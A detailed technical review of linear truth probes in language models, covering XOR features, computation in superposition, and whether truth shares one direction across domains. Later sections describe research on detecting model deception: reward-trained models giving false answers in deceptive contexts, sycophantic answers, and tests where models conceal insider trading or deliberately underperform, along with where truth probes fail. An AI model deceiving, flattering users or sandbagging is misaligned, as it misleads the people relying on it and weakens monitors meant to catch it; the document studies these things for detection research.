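Shah originally suggested that models compute XORs because they are useful. If a layer stores two features and their XOR, later layers can compute any boolean function of the two with a weighted sum and a threshold. An XOR with "not" helps in finding the truth of a negated statement, so a model might learn to combine "not" with almost every other feature. In a broader version of the suggestion, early layers compute many combinations because they cannot yet determine which ones later layers will need. If so, training that rewards sparse or compressed activations should remove the useless XORs, and deleting those XORs from an ordinary model should impair its ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

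Neuroscience offers a parallel in neurons that respond to nonlinear combinations of task variables. Shi and colleagues review work on these neurons, whose responses raise the dimension of neural activity and let linear classifiers make more distinctions. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that the prefrontal cortex at first encoded all available variables, then became increasingly low-dimensional once the animals had learned which combination predicted the outcome. That combination was an XOR that mattered for the task, so the parallel provides little evidence about XORs that never become useful.

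The remaining explanation is that a model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two attention heads (components that copy information between positions) carry the name to the full stop along two perpendicular directions, each with strength 0.5. Each head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so if one head shifts some of its attention to "not", its contribution might fall to 0.4. The vector for the name is then (0.5, 0.5) in affirmative statements and (0.4, 0.5) in negated ones. The average, (0.45, 0.5), is the name's vector, and half the difference, (0.05, 0), is the XOR component. The XOR component is about 7% as long as the name's vector, but it points in a different direction. If "not" is stored in a third dimension, a probe can read the XOR whenever the noise is small enough.

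This explanation accounts for the low salience of XORs without assuming that the model needs them. It doesn't immediately explain the result from the shuffled model, where the heads still had to divide their attention. Redundancy may explain the difference. If both heads lost the same share, the name's vector would become shorter without changing direction, and the XOR would be unreadable. When a trained model carries one feature along many routes, the other feature has more ways to change the first one's direction, and shuffling destroys those routes. Researchers could test this by switching off heads that both features share and checking whether the XOR disappears before the features do. On the existing evidence, this seems the most plausible explanation for pairs like the name and "not", while usefulness probably explains XORs with a natural meaning.

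### What later work has tested

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, responds directly to Marks with a toy network trained to make the AND of every pair of inputs readable. The network was not trained to make XORs readable, but a different weighted sum of the same neurons gives them. Reading an XOR requires larger weights than reading an original input, so Newgas expects ordinary probes, which are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, to favour the original input.

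The typical neuron outputs in the paper allow a rough check of Shah's argument. If each of the four kinds of neuron counts equally and other inputs add no noise, the XOR component is about half as long as the component for an original input. A difference-of-means probe trained with the second input off keeps 70% of its separation when the second input is on, and its threshold still gives the right answer in every case. The probe picks up some of the XOR, contrary to a strict reading of Newgas's explanation, but too little to harm generalization much. This calculation doesn't show whether XORs in language models are similarly strong.

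Neuroscientists measure this kind of damage by training a classifier under one condition and testing it under another, which they call cross-condition generalization. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains the method with coloured shapes. A classifier is trained to tell red circles from red triangles, then tested on blue ones. It transfers well if the average responses to the four stimuli form a square. If the XOR of shape and colour is represented as strongly as shape and colour themselves, the responses form a regular tetrahedron. A linear classifier can then learn any division of the four stimuli, but one trained on shapes of one colour does not transfer to the other.

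*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applies this measure to Llama and Qwen models playing a text game. The model saw a nonsense word, answered "left" or "right" and received a reward. From time to time, a hidden rule reversed the correct answer for every word, so the correct answer was an XOR of the word's group and the current rule. For the word's identity, ordinary and cross-condition accuracy were both about 99%. For the hidden rule, in models fine-tuned on the game, ordinary accuracy was 87% but cross-condition accuracy was only 67%.

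Zeng and Wang also trained models to keep each feature's direction the same across conditions, which in effect weakens the XOR components. The models then inferred a rule change from a single mistake in 43% of games, up from 16%. Like linear probes, a model's later layers read features with weighted sums, so strong XORs could hamper the model's own generalization as much as a probe's. Training might therefore keep many XORs weak, but the game is too specialized to show that this happens with truth.

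### Choosing the training statements

The remedy for a misleading XOR is to let the other feature vary. Suppose a fraction q of the training statements has the other value of b, with equal numbers of true and false statements in each group. The difference of means then points along

(1, 0, s(1 − 2q))

and at q = ½ the XOR drops out. With an XOR as strong as truth and the same noise as before, accuracy on the rarer kind of statement is 65% at q = 10%, 87% at q = 25% and 99.4% at q = 50%. The maximum-margin probe needs less balance. Without noise, it ignores the XOR as soon as the data contain true and false statements with both values of b. Centring each group separately does not help, because it removes b and leaves the XOR.

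*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a case where this matters for detecting deception. Reward training had taught a model to give a prescribed answer, which was true in compliant contexts and false in deceptive ones. The XOR of truth and the kind of context therefore determines the prescribed answer. A probe fitted only on compliant contexts cannot distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, a problem the paper calls perfect aliasing. Fitting a probe on both kinds of context separates the two. The paper also cites Kumar (2026), in which a change of style alone reduced the performance of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. Either an XOR of truth and style or an ordinary overlap between their vectors could cause such a failure.

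Marks worried that a safe training set would have to vary every feature the model represents, but it doesn't have to include every combination of them. If researchers choose the speaker, template, style and topic at random for each statement, independently of its truth, then every XOR of truth with these features or their combinations is also uncorrelated with truth on average. With 1,000 statements, chance correlations are typically about 0.03. A single dataset rarely provides this much variety. For example, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA fell to near chance on average across eight other datasets.

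Random choice only helps with features that researchers think to vary. For example, a set of short, single-sentence claims in English keeps length, language and conversational setting constant, however many speakers and topics it includes. Shah's argument suggests starting with the most salient features and those most likely to differ where the probe will be used. To measure how much each feature matters, researchers can leave one of its values out of the training data and test on that value alone. They should also try leaving out values of several features at once, because the losses in accuracy can add up.

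## How computing in superposition makes boolean functions readable

A layer can make the AND of every pair of features readable with far fewer neurons than there are pairs, provided that only a few features are active in any one text. Researchers call this computation in superposition. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, so a layer with one neuron per pair would need almost a hundred times as many neurons as an activation in LLaMA-2-13B has coordinates. The XOR of two features equals their sum minus twice their AND, so it becomes readable too, which could explain why Marks could read the XOR of two unrelated features.

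### Neurons that watch random subsets

For features with the values 0 and 1, a single neuron can compute a AND b as ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. Hänni and colleagues let each neuron watch a random subset of the features instead of just two:

output = ReLU(number of active features in the subset − 1)

The neuron fires when at least two features in its subset are active, but its output doesn't show which ones. To read a AND b, one averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both a and b. If both features are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. Otherwise, a neuron in the group fires only if its subset contains enough other active features, and few subsets do.

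Take 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and let each neuron watch each feature with probability p = 0.05. Each pair of features then has about 25 neurons that watch both. Suppose that s features are active in total. The average readout for a AND b depends on whether a and b are among them:

- If both are active, it is 1 + (s − 2)p, because every other active feature adds 1 to the neurons that watch it.
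- If only one is active, it is (s − 1)p. The active one cancels the −1, so any other active feature in the subset makes the neuron fire.
- If neither is active, it is roughly s²p²/2, because the neuron must watch two of the other active features.

| Active | Readout, 3 active features in total | Readout, 10 active features in total |
|---|---|---|
| Both a and b | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| Only one of them | 0.10 | 0.45 |
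| Neither | 0.01 | 0.10 |

With three active features, a threshold of ½ works well. Each readout averages about 25 neurons, so readouts vary from pair to pair, but the typical variation is only 0.06 when one of the two features is active. With ten active features, that variation is 0.13, and the readout exceeds ½ for about a third of the pairs with one active feature. A threshold of 0.9 would still separate nearly all cases, but the best threshold depends on how many features are active.

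### What the theorems guarantee

Hänni and colleagues require every readout to be within ε of the correct value for every input with at most s active features. Let m be the number of features and d the number of neurons. Their first theorem says that for any fixed s and large enough m, a layer exists that meets this standard for all pairwise ANDs with a width on the order of

log⁸ m / ε²

The proof sets p to log² m / √d. A pair of features then has about log⁴ m neurons in common, however wide the layer is. The fraction of those neurons that also take input from a given third feature is p, which shrinks as the layer gets wider.

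The width grows much more slowly than the number of pairs, but it starts out very large. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, log⁸ m is about 25 billion (using base 2). That is only 20 times less than the 500 billion pairs, and dividing by ε² removes most or all of that difference. The theorem therefore describes how the width grows but gives little information about layers of realistic size.

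A second theorem covers inputs that are themselves in superposition. For fixed s and any ε below 1, there are representation vectors for the m features and a layer, both with about √m / ε² dimensions (ignoring powers of log m), that make every pairwise AND readable within ε. The paper's abstract gives a larger width, m^(2/3), as does a rough estimate for randomly chosen vectors. In that estimate, each neuron takes input from about m/√d features, each adding interference of about 1/√d with a random sign. The total interference is therefore about √(m / d^1.5), which is small only if d is well above m^(2/3).

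Dense weights avoid this limit. According to a corollary in the paper, if m grows no faster than a fixed power of d, a layer with d inputs and d neurons can make all the ANDs readable with error at most about 1/√d, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

The third theorem shows that the weights don't have to be designed. If each feature has its own input coordinate, the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, and there are no constant terms, then about 1/ε² neurons are enough, except with negligible probability. The readout adds the activations of the neurons whose weights for a and b have the same sign and subtracts those of the others.

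A simplified case with weights of +1 and −1 shows why this works. If only a and b are active, neurons whose weights for a and b have the same sign receive +2 or −2, so their average output after the ReLU is 1. Neurons with opposite signs receive 0 and output 0. If only a is active, both groups average ½. The difference between the two averages is therefore 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise, which is a AND b.

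Hänni and colleagues extend this to superposed inputs if all activations have nearly the same length. Otherwise, their construction takes three layers instead of one. The condition may roughly hold in transformers, because they rescale activations before each layer.

However, the input features must be readable with a small error, and a probe that classifies them perfectly isn't enough. Suppose one feature is true when x > 0 and another when y > 0, and some points lie arbitrarily close to these boundaries. Linear probes classify both features perfectly, but Hänni and colleagues prove that no single MLP layer makes their AND linearly separable. The layer's output changes only gradually with its input, whereas the AND can switch between two nearly identical points. A perfectly accurate truth probe therefore doesn't guarantee that the next layer can combine truth with other features.

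### From AND to XOR

As shown earlier,

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

where the product ab is a AND b. The residual stream still contains a and b after the layer has added its output, so one probe can read all three terms. If each term is readable within ε, the XOR is readable within 4ε.

The factor of 2 makes XOR more fragile than AND. With three active features in the numerical example, the XOR readout averages 0.80 if exactly one of a and b is active, −0.10 if both are, and −0.01 if neither is. With ten active features, it averages 0.10 if exactly one is active and −0.20 if neither is, but the readout for exactly one typically varies by 0.26 between pairs. A probe then often misclassifies one case as the other, although AND is still fairly easy to read.

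Truth in the Paris statements is the XOR of the city-country match and "not". A layer that made all pairwise ANDs readable would therefore also make their truth readable, even if training never rewarded the model for judging negated statements. This could contribute to the general truth direction in the middle layers, though none of these theorems shows that it does.

Applying the XOR formula twice gives the XOR of three features:

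a XOR b XOR c = a + b + c − 2(ab + ac + bc) + 4abc

If at most two of the three are ever active, the last term is always 0 and pairwise ANDs are enough. If all three can be active together, leaving it out gives −3 instead of 1 when they are, and no other weights on the remaining terms give the XOR for all eight combinations of a, b and c. Four of these combinations have an odd number of active features, so their XOR is 1, and the other four have an even number, so their XOR is 0. Each combination of a and b occurs exactly once in each group, so any function of a and b alone has the same average in both groups. The same is true for the other pairs. A weighted sum of single features and pairwise ANDs therefore also has the same average in both groups, so no threshold on it can separate them.

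A layer can also make ANDs of three or more features readable if its neurons take input from larger subsets of features and subtract more than 1. But the formula for the XOR of n features has a term for every subset, and the absolute values of its weights add up to (3ⁿ − 1)/2, which is 4 for two features, 13 for three and 29,524 for ten. Small errors in the ANDs can therefore add up to an error that makes the readout useless, so readable XORs of pairs don't imply readable XORs of many features.

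### The circuit that training finds

Newgas trained a network on the all-pairs task to see whether it would learn the construction with random subsets. In the main experiments, the network had 100 features with three active at a time, 1,000 ReLU neurons and a linear readout for every pair. Both features in a pair are usually inactive, so Newgas weighted the loss to make pairs with zero, one and two active features count equally.

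The network learned a different solution, in which every neuron responds to every feature. Each neuron uses only two weight values, typically about 0.1 for a random three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. For any two features a and b, the neurons therefore fall into four classes according to their weights on a and b. The table gives the output of each class when the constant term is 0.05 and no other features are active.

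| Class | Weight for a | Weight for b | Neither active | Only a | Only b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A, B1, B2 and C stand for the average outputs of the classes, different weighted sums of them give different functions:

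- a AND b = 4A − 4B1 − 4B2 + 4C
- a = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C
- a XOR b = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C

(The paper prints the second formula with B1 and B2 swapped, which gives b instead of a.) A network trained only on AND also makes XOR readable because four classes and four combinations of inputs are enough to produce any boolean function of a and b.

However, the weights for XOR are larger. Its readout vector is about 3.5 times as long as the one for a. The ratio would be about 2.4 if the classes were equally large, but XOR relies most on class C, which contains only about 6% of the neurons after training. A longer vector picks up more noise from the other active features.

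The larger weights also limit how much of the XOR a probe for a picks up from data where b is always inactive. With the actual class sizes, the shortest vector that fits such data keeps about 87% of its separation when b is active, compared with 70% in the earlier estimate, which assumed equal class sizes.

Training produces the dense circuit partly because its readout can average over all the neurons, although each one is noisier than a neuron that responds to only a small subset of features. Newgas estimates that the variance of the readout is proportional to s²/d for the dense circuit and to s/(√d log² m) for the one with random subsets, so the dense circuit is better when few features are active. The penalty on large weights also favors spreading a computation over many neurons. Even with as many neurons as pairs, the network didn't assign one neuron to each pair.

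With about ten or more active features, training often settled on poorer solutions than the dense circuit, such as outputting 0.4(a + b). In another experiment, Newgas left the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The loss was worse by a constant factor, and the readout weights followed a similar pattern, much as one would expect from the theorem about random weights.

### Why computing costs more than storing

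Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds for computing in superposition. If the number of active features is fixed, storing m′ features takes on the order of log m′ dimensions. Computing m′ features can take at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, storage takes about 14 dimensions, while computation can take at least several thousand neurons.

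This is because the parameters must encode which function the network computes. Suppose one architecture must be able to implement any reordering of m′ features, depending on its parameters. There are m′! reorderings, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is about 18 million for a million features. A network with a fixed number of layers of width n has on the order of n² parameters. If each holds only a few bits, n² must be at least proportional to m′ log m′. The same argument applies to arbitrary lists of pairwise ANDs.

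Their own construction uses about √m′ log m′ neurons, which is close to this bound. It assigns each input feature a random set of neurons and reads the feature back by averaging over that set. Thresholds at ½ then remove the interference, so errors don't build up from one layer to the next. The results are exact when at most two features are active, but Shi and colleagues report that the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of active features.

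Hänni and colleagues' layer for superposed inputs can use fewer neurons than the lower bound for arbitrary outputs because it computes the AND of every pair of features. This is one fixed task, so the parameters don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. With m features, the layer computes about m²/2 ANDs using around √m neurons, while the bound for that many arbitrary outputs is roughly m neurons. The bound therefore limits how many arbitrary combinations a model can learn to compute, such as facts about particular people, but not how many become readable as a by-product.

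### Do trained toys compute in superposition?

Showing that a trained network computes in superposition is harder than constructing one that does. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to output ReLU(x) for each of 100 rarely active inputs between −1 and 1. A network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest has a loss of 0.083 per active input. Their network had a lower loss, apparently because it computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. They cautioned that this might not be quite the same as computation in superposition.

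Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network stored its inputs along random vectors that weren't exactly perpendicular, so a direct connection to the output carried a linear mixing of the inputs, which the neurons also had to correct. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, the network no longer beat the simple strategy, and a network already trained with mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it.

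*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) left out the mixing and changed the loss. When trained on the usual squared error, the network again handled half of the inputs and ignored the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well, and the simple strategy's loss was 28 times as high as the network's. Higher powers penalize large errors more. For example, an error of 0.6 on half of the inputs gives a lower average squared error than an error of 0.45 on all of them (0.18 against 0.20), but a higher average fourth power (0.065 against 0.041).

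They also worked out most of the mechanism. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs, and the readout approximately inverts this code. In every pair of inputs they tested, moving the first input's pattern of activity to the second input's neurons made the second input's output the largest. All outputs are about 19% too small, which reduces interference with inactive ones. In *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) found a similar code in a network that had to identify which inputs were active.

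Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers on the 100-input task, so the dispute is partly researchers correcting their own work. The latest version is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, at least for single-input functions. Newgas's network adds evidence for ANDs, although its inputs weren't in superposition. In both cases, researchers changed the loss to give more weight to rare or large errors, and it is unclear whether predicting the next token creates a similar pressure.

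### Random weights and the shuffled network

Hänni and colleagues suggest that the theorem about random weights could explain Marks's XORs as combinations that the model never uses. But Marks's control seems to contradict this, because when LLaMA-2-13B's weights were shuffled, the XOR probe did no better than a probe for OR.

The two results are compatible if the shuffled network's ANDs are too weak for a probe to find. The theorem fixes the number of active features and lets the layer be as wide as necessary. In a random ReLU layer with 100 equally strong active features, the component of the output that depends jointly on a and b is only about 8% as long as the component for a alone. The noise-to-signal ratio of the AND readout grows roughly as s/√d, where s is the number of active features and d is the number of dimensions. So s has to be well below √d, which is about 72 for 5,120 dimensions.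 Newgas's random layer had only three active features.

The theorem's readout also requires knowing the layer's weights, while Marks's probe had to learn from about 1,200 training statements. That many statements were enough for nearly perfect accuracy in the original model, so its XOR components must have been much easier to detect. Random mixing alone therefore doesn't explain the XORs in LLaMA-2-13B well, though training may have strengthened combinations that were weakly present from the start. Measuring the length of the XOR component relative to the noise in the original and shuffled networks would test this better than comparing probe accuracies.

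### Error correction in language models

Evidence from language models is mostly indirect. If a model computes in superposition over many layers, small readout errors can grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues' deep construction therefore alternates layers that compute ANDs with layers that correct errors. The correcting layers use ReLUs to round any value less than ⅓ away from a whole number to that number. If a model works like this, small changes to its activations should not affect its output, but a large enough change along a feature's direction should. Earlier work found such plateaus around GPT-2's activations, and Hänni and colleagues cite it as weak evidence of error correction.

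In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether feature directions have a special status in six open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated activations in an early layer by increasing angles and measured the effect near the end of the model. Some rotations were towards a single candidate feature, such as gender or wealth, and others towards a mixture of two. They modelled the response as a function of

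w₁|x₁|^q + w₂|x₂|^q

where x₁ and x₂ are the components of the disturbance along the two directions, and w₁ and w₂ describe how sensitive the model is to each. If q is 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as a pure direction. Such a model also can't favour more directions than it has dimensions, as superposition would require. If q is above 2, pure directions have a larger effect.

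For directions computed as differences of means between matched prompts, q was about 2.3. It was lower, but still above 2, for sparse autoencoder vectors and for directions found by searching for the largest downstream effect. For random directions and principal components, it was close to 2.

At q = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% larger than a pure one to have the same effect. If the formula also holds for mixtures of many features, an even mixture of 100 would have to be about 35% larger. The result is consistent with error correction, but it could also occur in a model that favours some directions without having more features than dimensions. The experiment also doesn't identify any AND or XOR that the models compute from these features.

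## Which kinds of truth share a direction

A model might represent the truth of sums, statements about cities and chatbot replies with one vector, or with a separate vector for each kind, and researchers disagree about which. Some have trained probes on a few kinds of text and found that they also work on other kinds. Others have found that probes trained on different tasks point in nearly perpendicular directions and fail on each other's tasks. Neither result is conclusive by itself, because a probe can fail on new data even if the model has a single truth vector, and can work on several tasks even if the model has several.

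### The case for a shared direction

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* is the broadest attempt to find a shared direction, using 49 datasets from 17 kinds of task. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA failed on other datasets, but training on 41 datasets made it generalize much better. The other eight datasets covered three kinds of task absent from training: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completions. On these, a difference-of-means probe for LLaMA-2-7B-chat was 70.5% accurate, compared with 64.8% for asking the model whether the answer was correct. The probe for Mistral-7B was 77.1% accurate. Training on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples in each.

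However, these probes used a long vector made from the outputs of selected attention heads in different layers, rather than a single direction in the residual stream, so one head could supply the signal for summaries and another for questions. Probes on ordinary activations were at least three points less accurate. Part of the shared signal could also be GPT-4's style, since GPT-4 wrote many of the false answers.

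The comparison between probe types fits the idea that interference tilts the direction a trained probe learns. Logistic regression was more accurate than the difference of means when the training data included the test dataset (79.1% against 71.6%). It was slightly less accurate on new kinds of task (69.2% against 70.5%), and five points less accurate on Mistral-7B.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained its probes on simpler data, the affirmative and negated statements on six topics from Bürger and colleagues. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", to exam and trivia questions, and to questions about a passage in the prompt. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, they ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. The MMLU-trained probes had only about 4,000 training examples for 4,096 coordinates, so overfitting may explain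 why they did worse.

The paper counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which only requires the probe to do better than chance. In a more practical test, the probe filtered the model's answers to trivia questions. Of all the answers, 55% were correct. The probe accepted 80% of them, and 64% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so its output was related to truth but did not remove most of the errors.

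### The case for separate directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, came to the opposite conclusion. They had Qwen 2.5 7B and two other models answer seven sets of questions on general knowledge, reading passages, biology and mathematics. Another language model graded the answers, and they trained logistic regression probes to predict the grade from the activation at the end of each answer. Probes for general knowledge transferred to one another, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When a penalty forced most weights to zero, most pairs shared less than 15% of their remaining coordinates.

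"Orthogonal" overstates how different these directions are. Two random vectors with 3,584 coordinates, as in Qwen's activations, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so even 0.3 would suggest shared structure. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports lower similarities between directions for two science exams and TruthfulQA, with no pair above 0.31 in any of its five models. In three of the models, even the directions for the two science exams had a similarity below 0.16 in absolute value. A model is unlikely to have one notion of truth for general science exams and another for biology exams, so the low similarity probably has some other cause. One possible cause, as in the earlier example with truth and formality, is that two probes for the same truth vector avoid different interfering features.

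The transfer tests are harder to dismiss. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks together and tested it on a seventh, where it did much worse than a probe trained on that task. The best weighted sum of separate probes for the six tasks also did worse, even though they chose the weights using the seventh task's labels. A nonlinear probe with 16 sub-networks did no better than a linear one.

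However, their probes predict whether the model's own answer is right, which differs somewhat from judging a given statement. A probe can predict this by detecting signs of uncertainty, which may well differ between a trivia question and a math word problem. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether "Paris is in France" and "37 + 15 = 52" share a direction.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

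Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are partly right. On their view, a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in a few domains and some that work in only one. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with five kinds of truth:

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
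| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100. | 99 < 90. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on an action ("This is wrong" or "This is not wrong") | The opposite verdict |

Google's Gemini wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds, and the ethical examples came from an existing dataset. Logistic regression probes on layer 33 transferred well between all five kinds. The probe for definitional truth, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. Some of this transfer may come from how Gemini made the false statements. It made some by adding "not", as with Peter Pan, so "not" is probably more common in false statements than in true ones across the first four kinds.

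The probes failed on two new sets of lies, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first set contains sycophantic answers, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again after adding a short biography of an expert who favours a particular option. If the model first chose A but switched to D when the expert favoured D, they counted D as a lie. They paired it with a case in which the same expert favoured A and the model answered A. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement.

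These answers may not all be lies. An expert's opinion is evidence, so the model might have changed its assessment of the question, in which case a truth probe should not react. The model gave in only 8.5% of the time, and less often when its first answer had been confident or correct. Ying and colleagues got the same results when they kept only the confident cases or only the correct ones, which makes persuasion less likely but does not rule it out.

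For the second set, the prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by a true or false statement. A true statement counts as the lie here because it goes against the user's request. A probe that detected literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 on these reversed labels, and one that detected compliance with the request would have an AUROC near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they hardly tracked either. A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, so it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

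Probes transferred better, but unevenly, to other forms of deception. Ying and colleagues used existing tests in which a model conceals insider trading, deliberately underperforms or lies while playing a role. Some of these tests come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who trained a linear probe on factual claims to detect strategic deception. That probe also failed on the sycophantic and reversed sets, so a probe that detects deliberate scheming may not detect flattery.

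A single probe trained on all the domains worked well on each, about as well as the best probe for that domain. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one domain fail to find it. However, a joint probe can also succeed when the model has no shared truth vector. Suppose true and false examples differ only along (1, 0) for factual statements and only along (0, 1) for sycophantic answers. The separate probes are then perpendicular and perform at chance on each other's domain, while their sum, the joint probe (1, 1), classifies both sets perfectly. Azizian and colleagues similarly found that one probe trained on all seven of their tasks nearly matched the separate probes, as did the plain sum of the separate probe vectors.

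Testing a probe on a domain left out of its joint training can distinguish the two possibilities, because a shared vector should also work on that domain. Probes had moderate success on this test with the 41 training datasets, but mostly failed with the six question-answering tasks. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues was trained on labelled examples from every domain, so its success shows that one linear probe can work on all of them, but not that the domains share a feature.

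### Comparing probes by their readouts

Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly which probes would transfer to which domains. They used Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which for two probe vectors b₁ and b₂ is

cos_Σ(b₁, b₂) = (b₁·Σb₂) / √((b₁·Σb₁)(b₂·Σb₂))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations, true and false together. Replacing Σ with the identity matrix gives the plain cosine similarity. Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis version explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, and the plain version explained 56%.

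The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' readouts on the test data, because the numerator is the covariance of the readouts and the two factors under the root are their variances. Plain cosine similarity compares the weights instead, including weights on directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose that activations vary only along the first of two coordinates. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) then give identical readouts up to a constant, so their Mahalanobis similarity is 1, but their plain cosine similarity is −0.8. Ying and colleagues estimate that the real activations they studied vary along fewer than 100 or 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so most of a probe's weights have little effect on its output.

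They leave the near-linear relationship with AUROC unexplained, but a short calculation accounts for most of it. Each domain's own probe is nearly perfect, so its readout closely follows the true labels. Another probe's correlation with that readout is then roughly its correlation ρ with the labels. If its readouts are normally distributed within each group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, its AUROC is

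Φ(√2 ρ / √(1 − ρ²))

This gives 0.67 for a correlation of 0.3, 0.79 for 0.5 and 0.92 for 0.7, which is almost a straight line.

The measure comes close to testing the probe on the new domain, so an R² of 0.98 is less remarkable than it looks. It also requires a probe trained on that domain, and anyone with the labels to train one could measure transfer directly. Its main value here is to show how poorly plain cosine similarity predicts transfer. Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.59 between the two, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the use of plain similarity.

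### Erasing general and specific directions

To isolate directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues removed them one after another. They trained a probe on all domains, deleted the component of every activation along its vector, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions were all accurate in every domain. The very first ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. They next removed directions that only some of the domains shared. Finally, they trained probes on single domains and found directions that were accurate in their own domain but mostly near chance elsewhere. (The main text gives 14 removed directions before this last step, while the appendix gives 21 or 22.)

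This shows that each dataset contains its own linear signal that matches the labels, but that signal may not be truth. With so many truth-related directions gone, the remaining probes might rely on differences in wording between the true and false statements in one dataset. Testing on held-out statements from the same dataset cannot rule this out.

A second experiment used LEACE, a method that makes the average activations of true and false statements equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Ying and colleagues applied it to one kind of truth at a time and retrained all the probes. Probes for the erased kind dropped to chance, but probes for the other kinds still classified their own statements perfectly. If all five kinds had relied on a single direction, erasing it would have reduced every probe to chance. The retrained probes also transferred to some domains and failed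 on others, depending on which kind was erased. The simplest explanation is that the kinds partially overlap. For example, definitional and empirical truth might share some directions while ethical and logical truth share others.

### Before and after chat training

The training that turns a base model into a chat model partly causes the failure on sycophancy. In the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth separated sycophantic from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. The probe directions for sycophancy and for the other kinds of truth also became less similar. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only when Ying and colleagues trained the probes with a much stronger penalty on large weights.

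They suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison doesn't show that the shift causes sycophancy, because training that rewards agreement could change behaviour and activations independently. Persuasion could also explain the result. If chat training makes a model give more weight to a user's expertise, the model may come to represent the expert's answer as true, leaving less for a truth probe to detect. In either case, 0.74 is too low for reliable detection, so chat training cannot be the whole explanation.

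### Counting and arithmetic

The domains in these experiments differ in subject matter, but most of the statements are easy to check. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and made the statements harder to check. For some of their tasks, the table shows what share of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's layer-25 activations lies along each task's own truth direction.

| Statement | Share along truth direction |
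|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | 17% |
| Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany (abridged). | 29% |
| Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
| Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1% |
| 37 + 15 = 52. | 1.0% |
| (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | 0.7% |
| (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | 0.5% |

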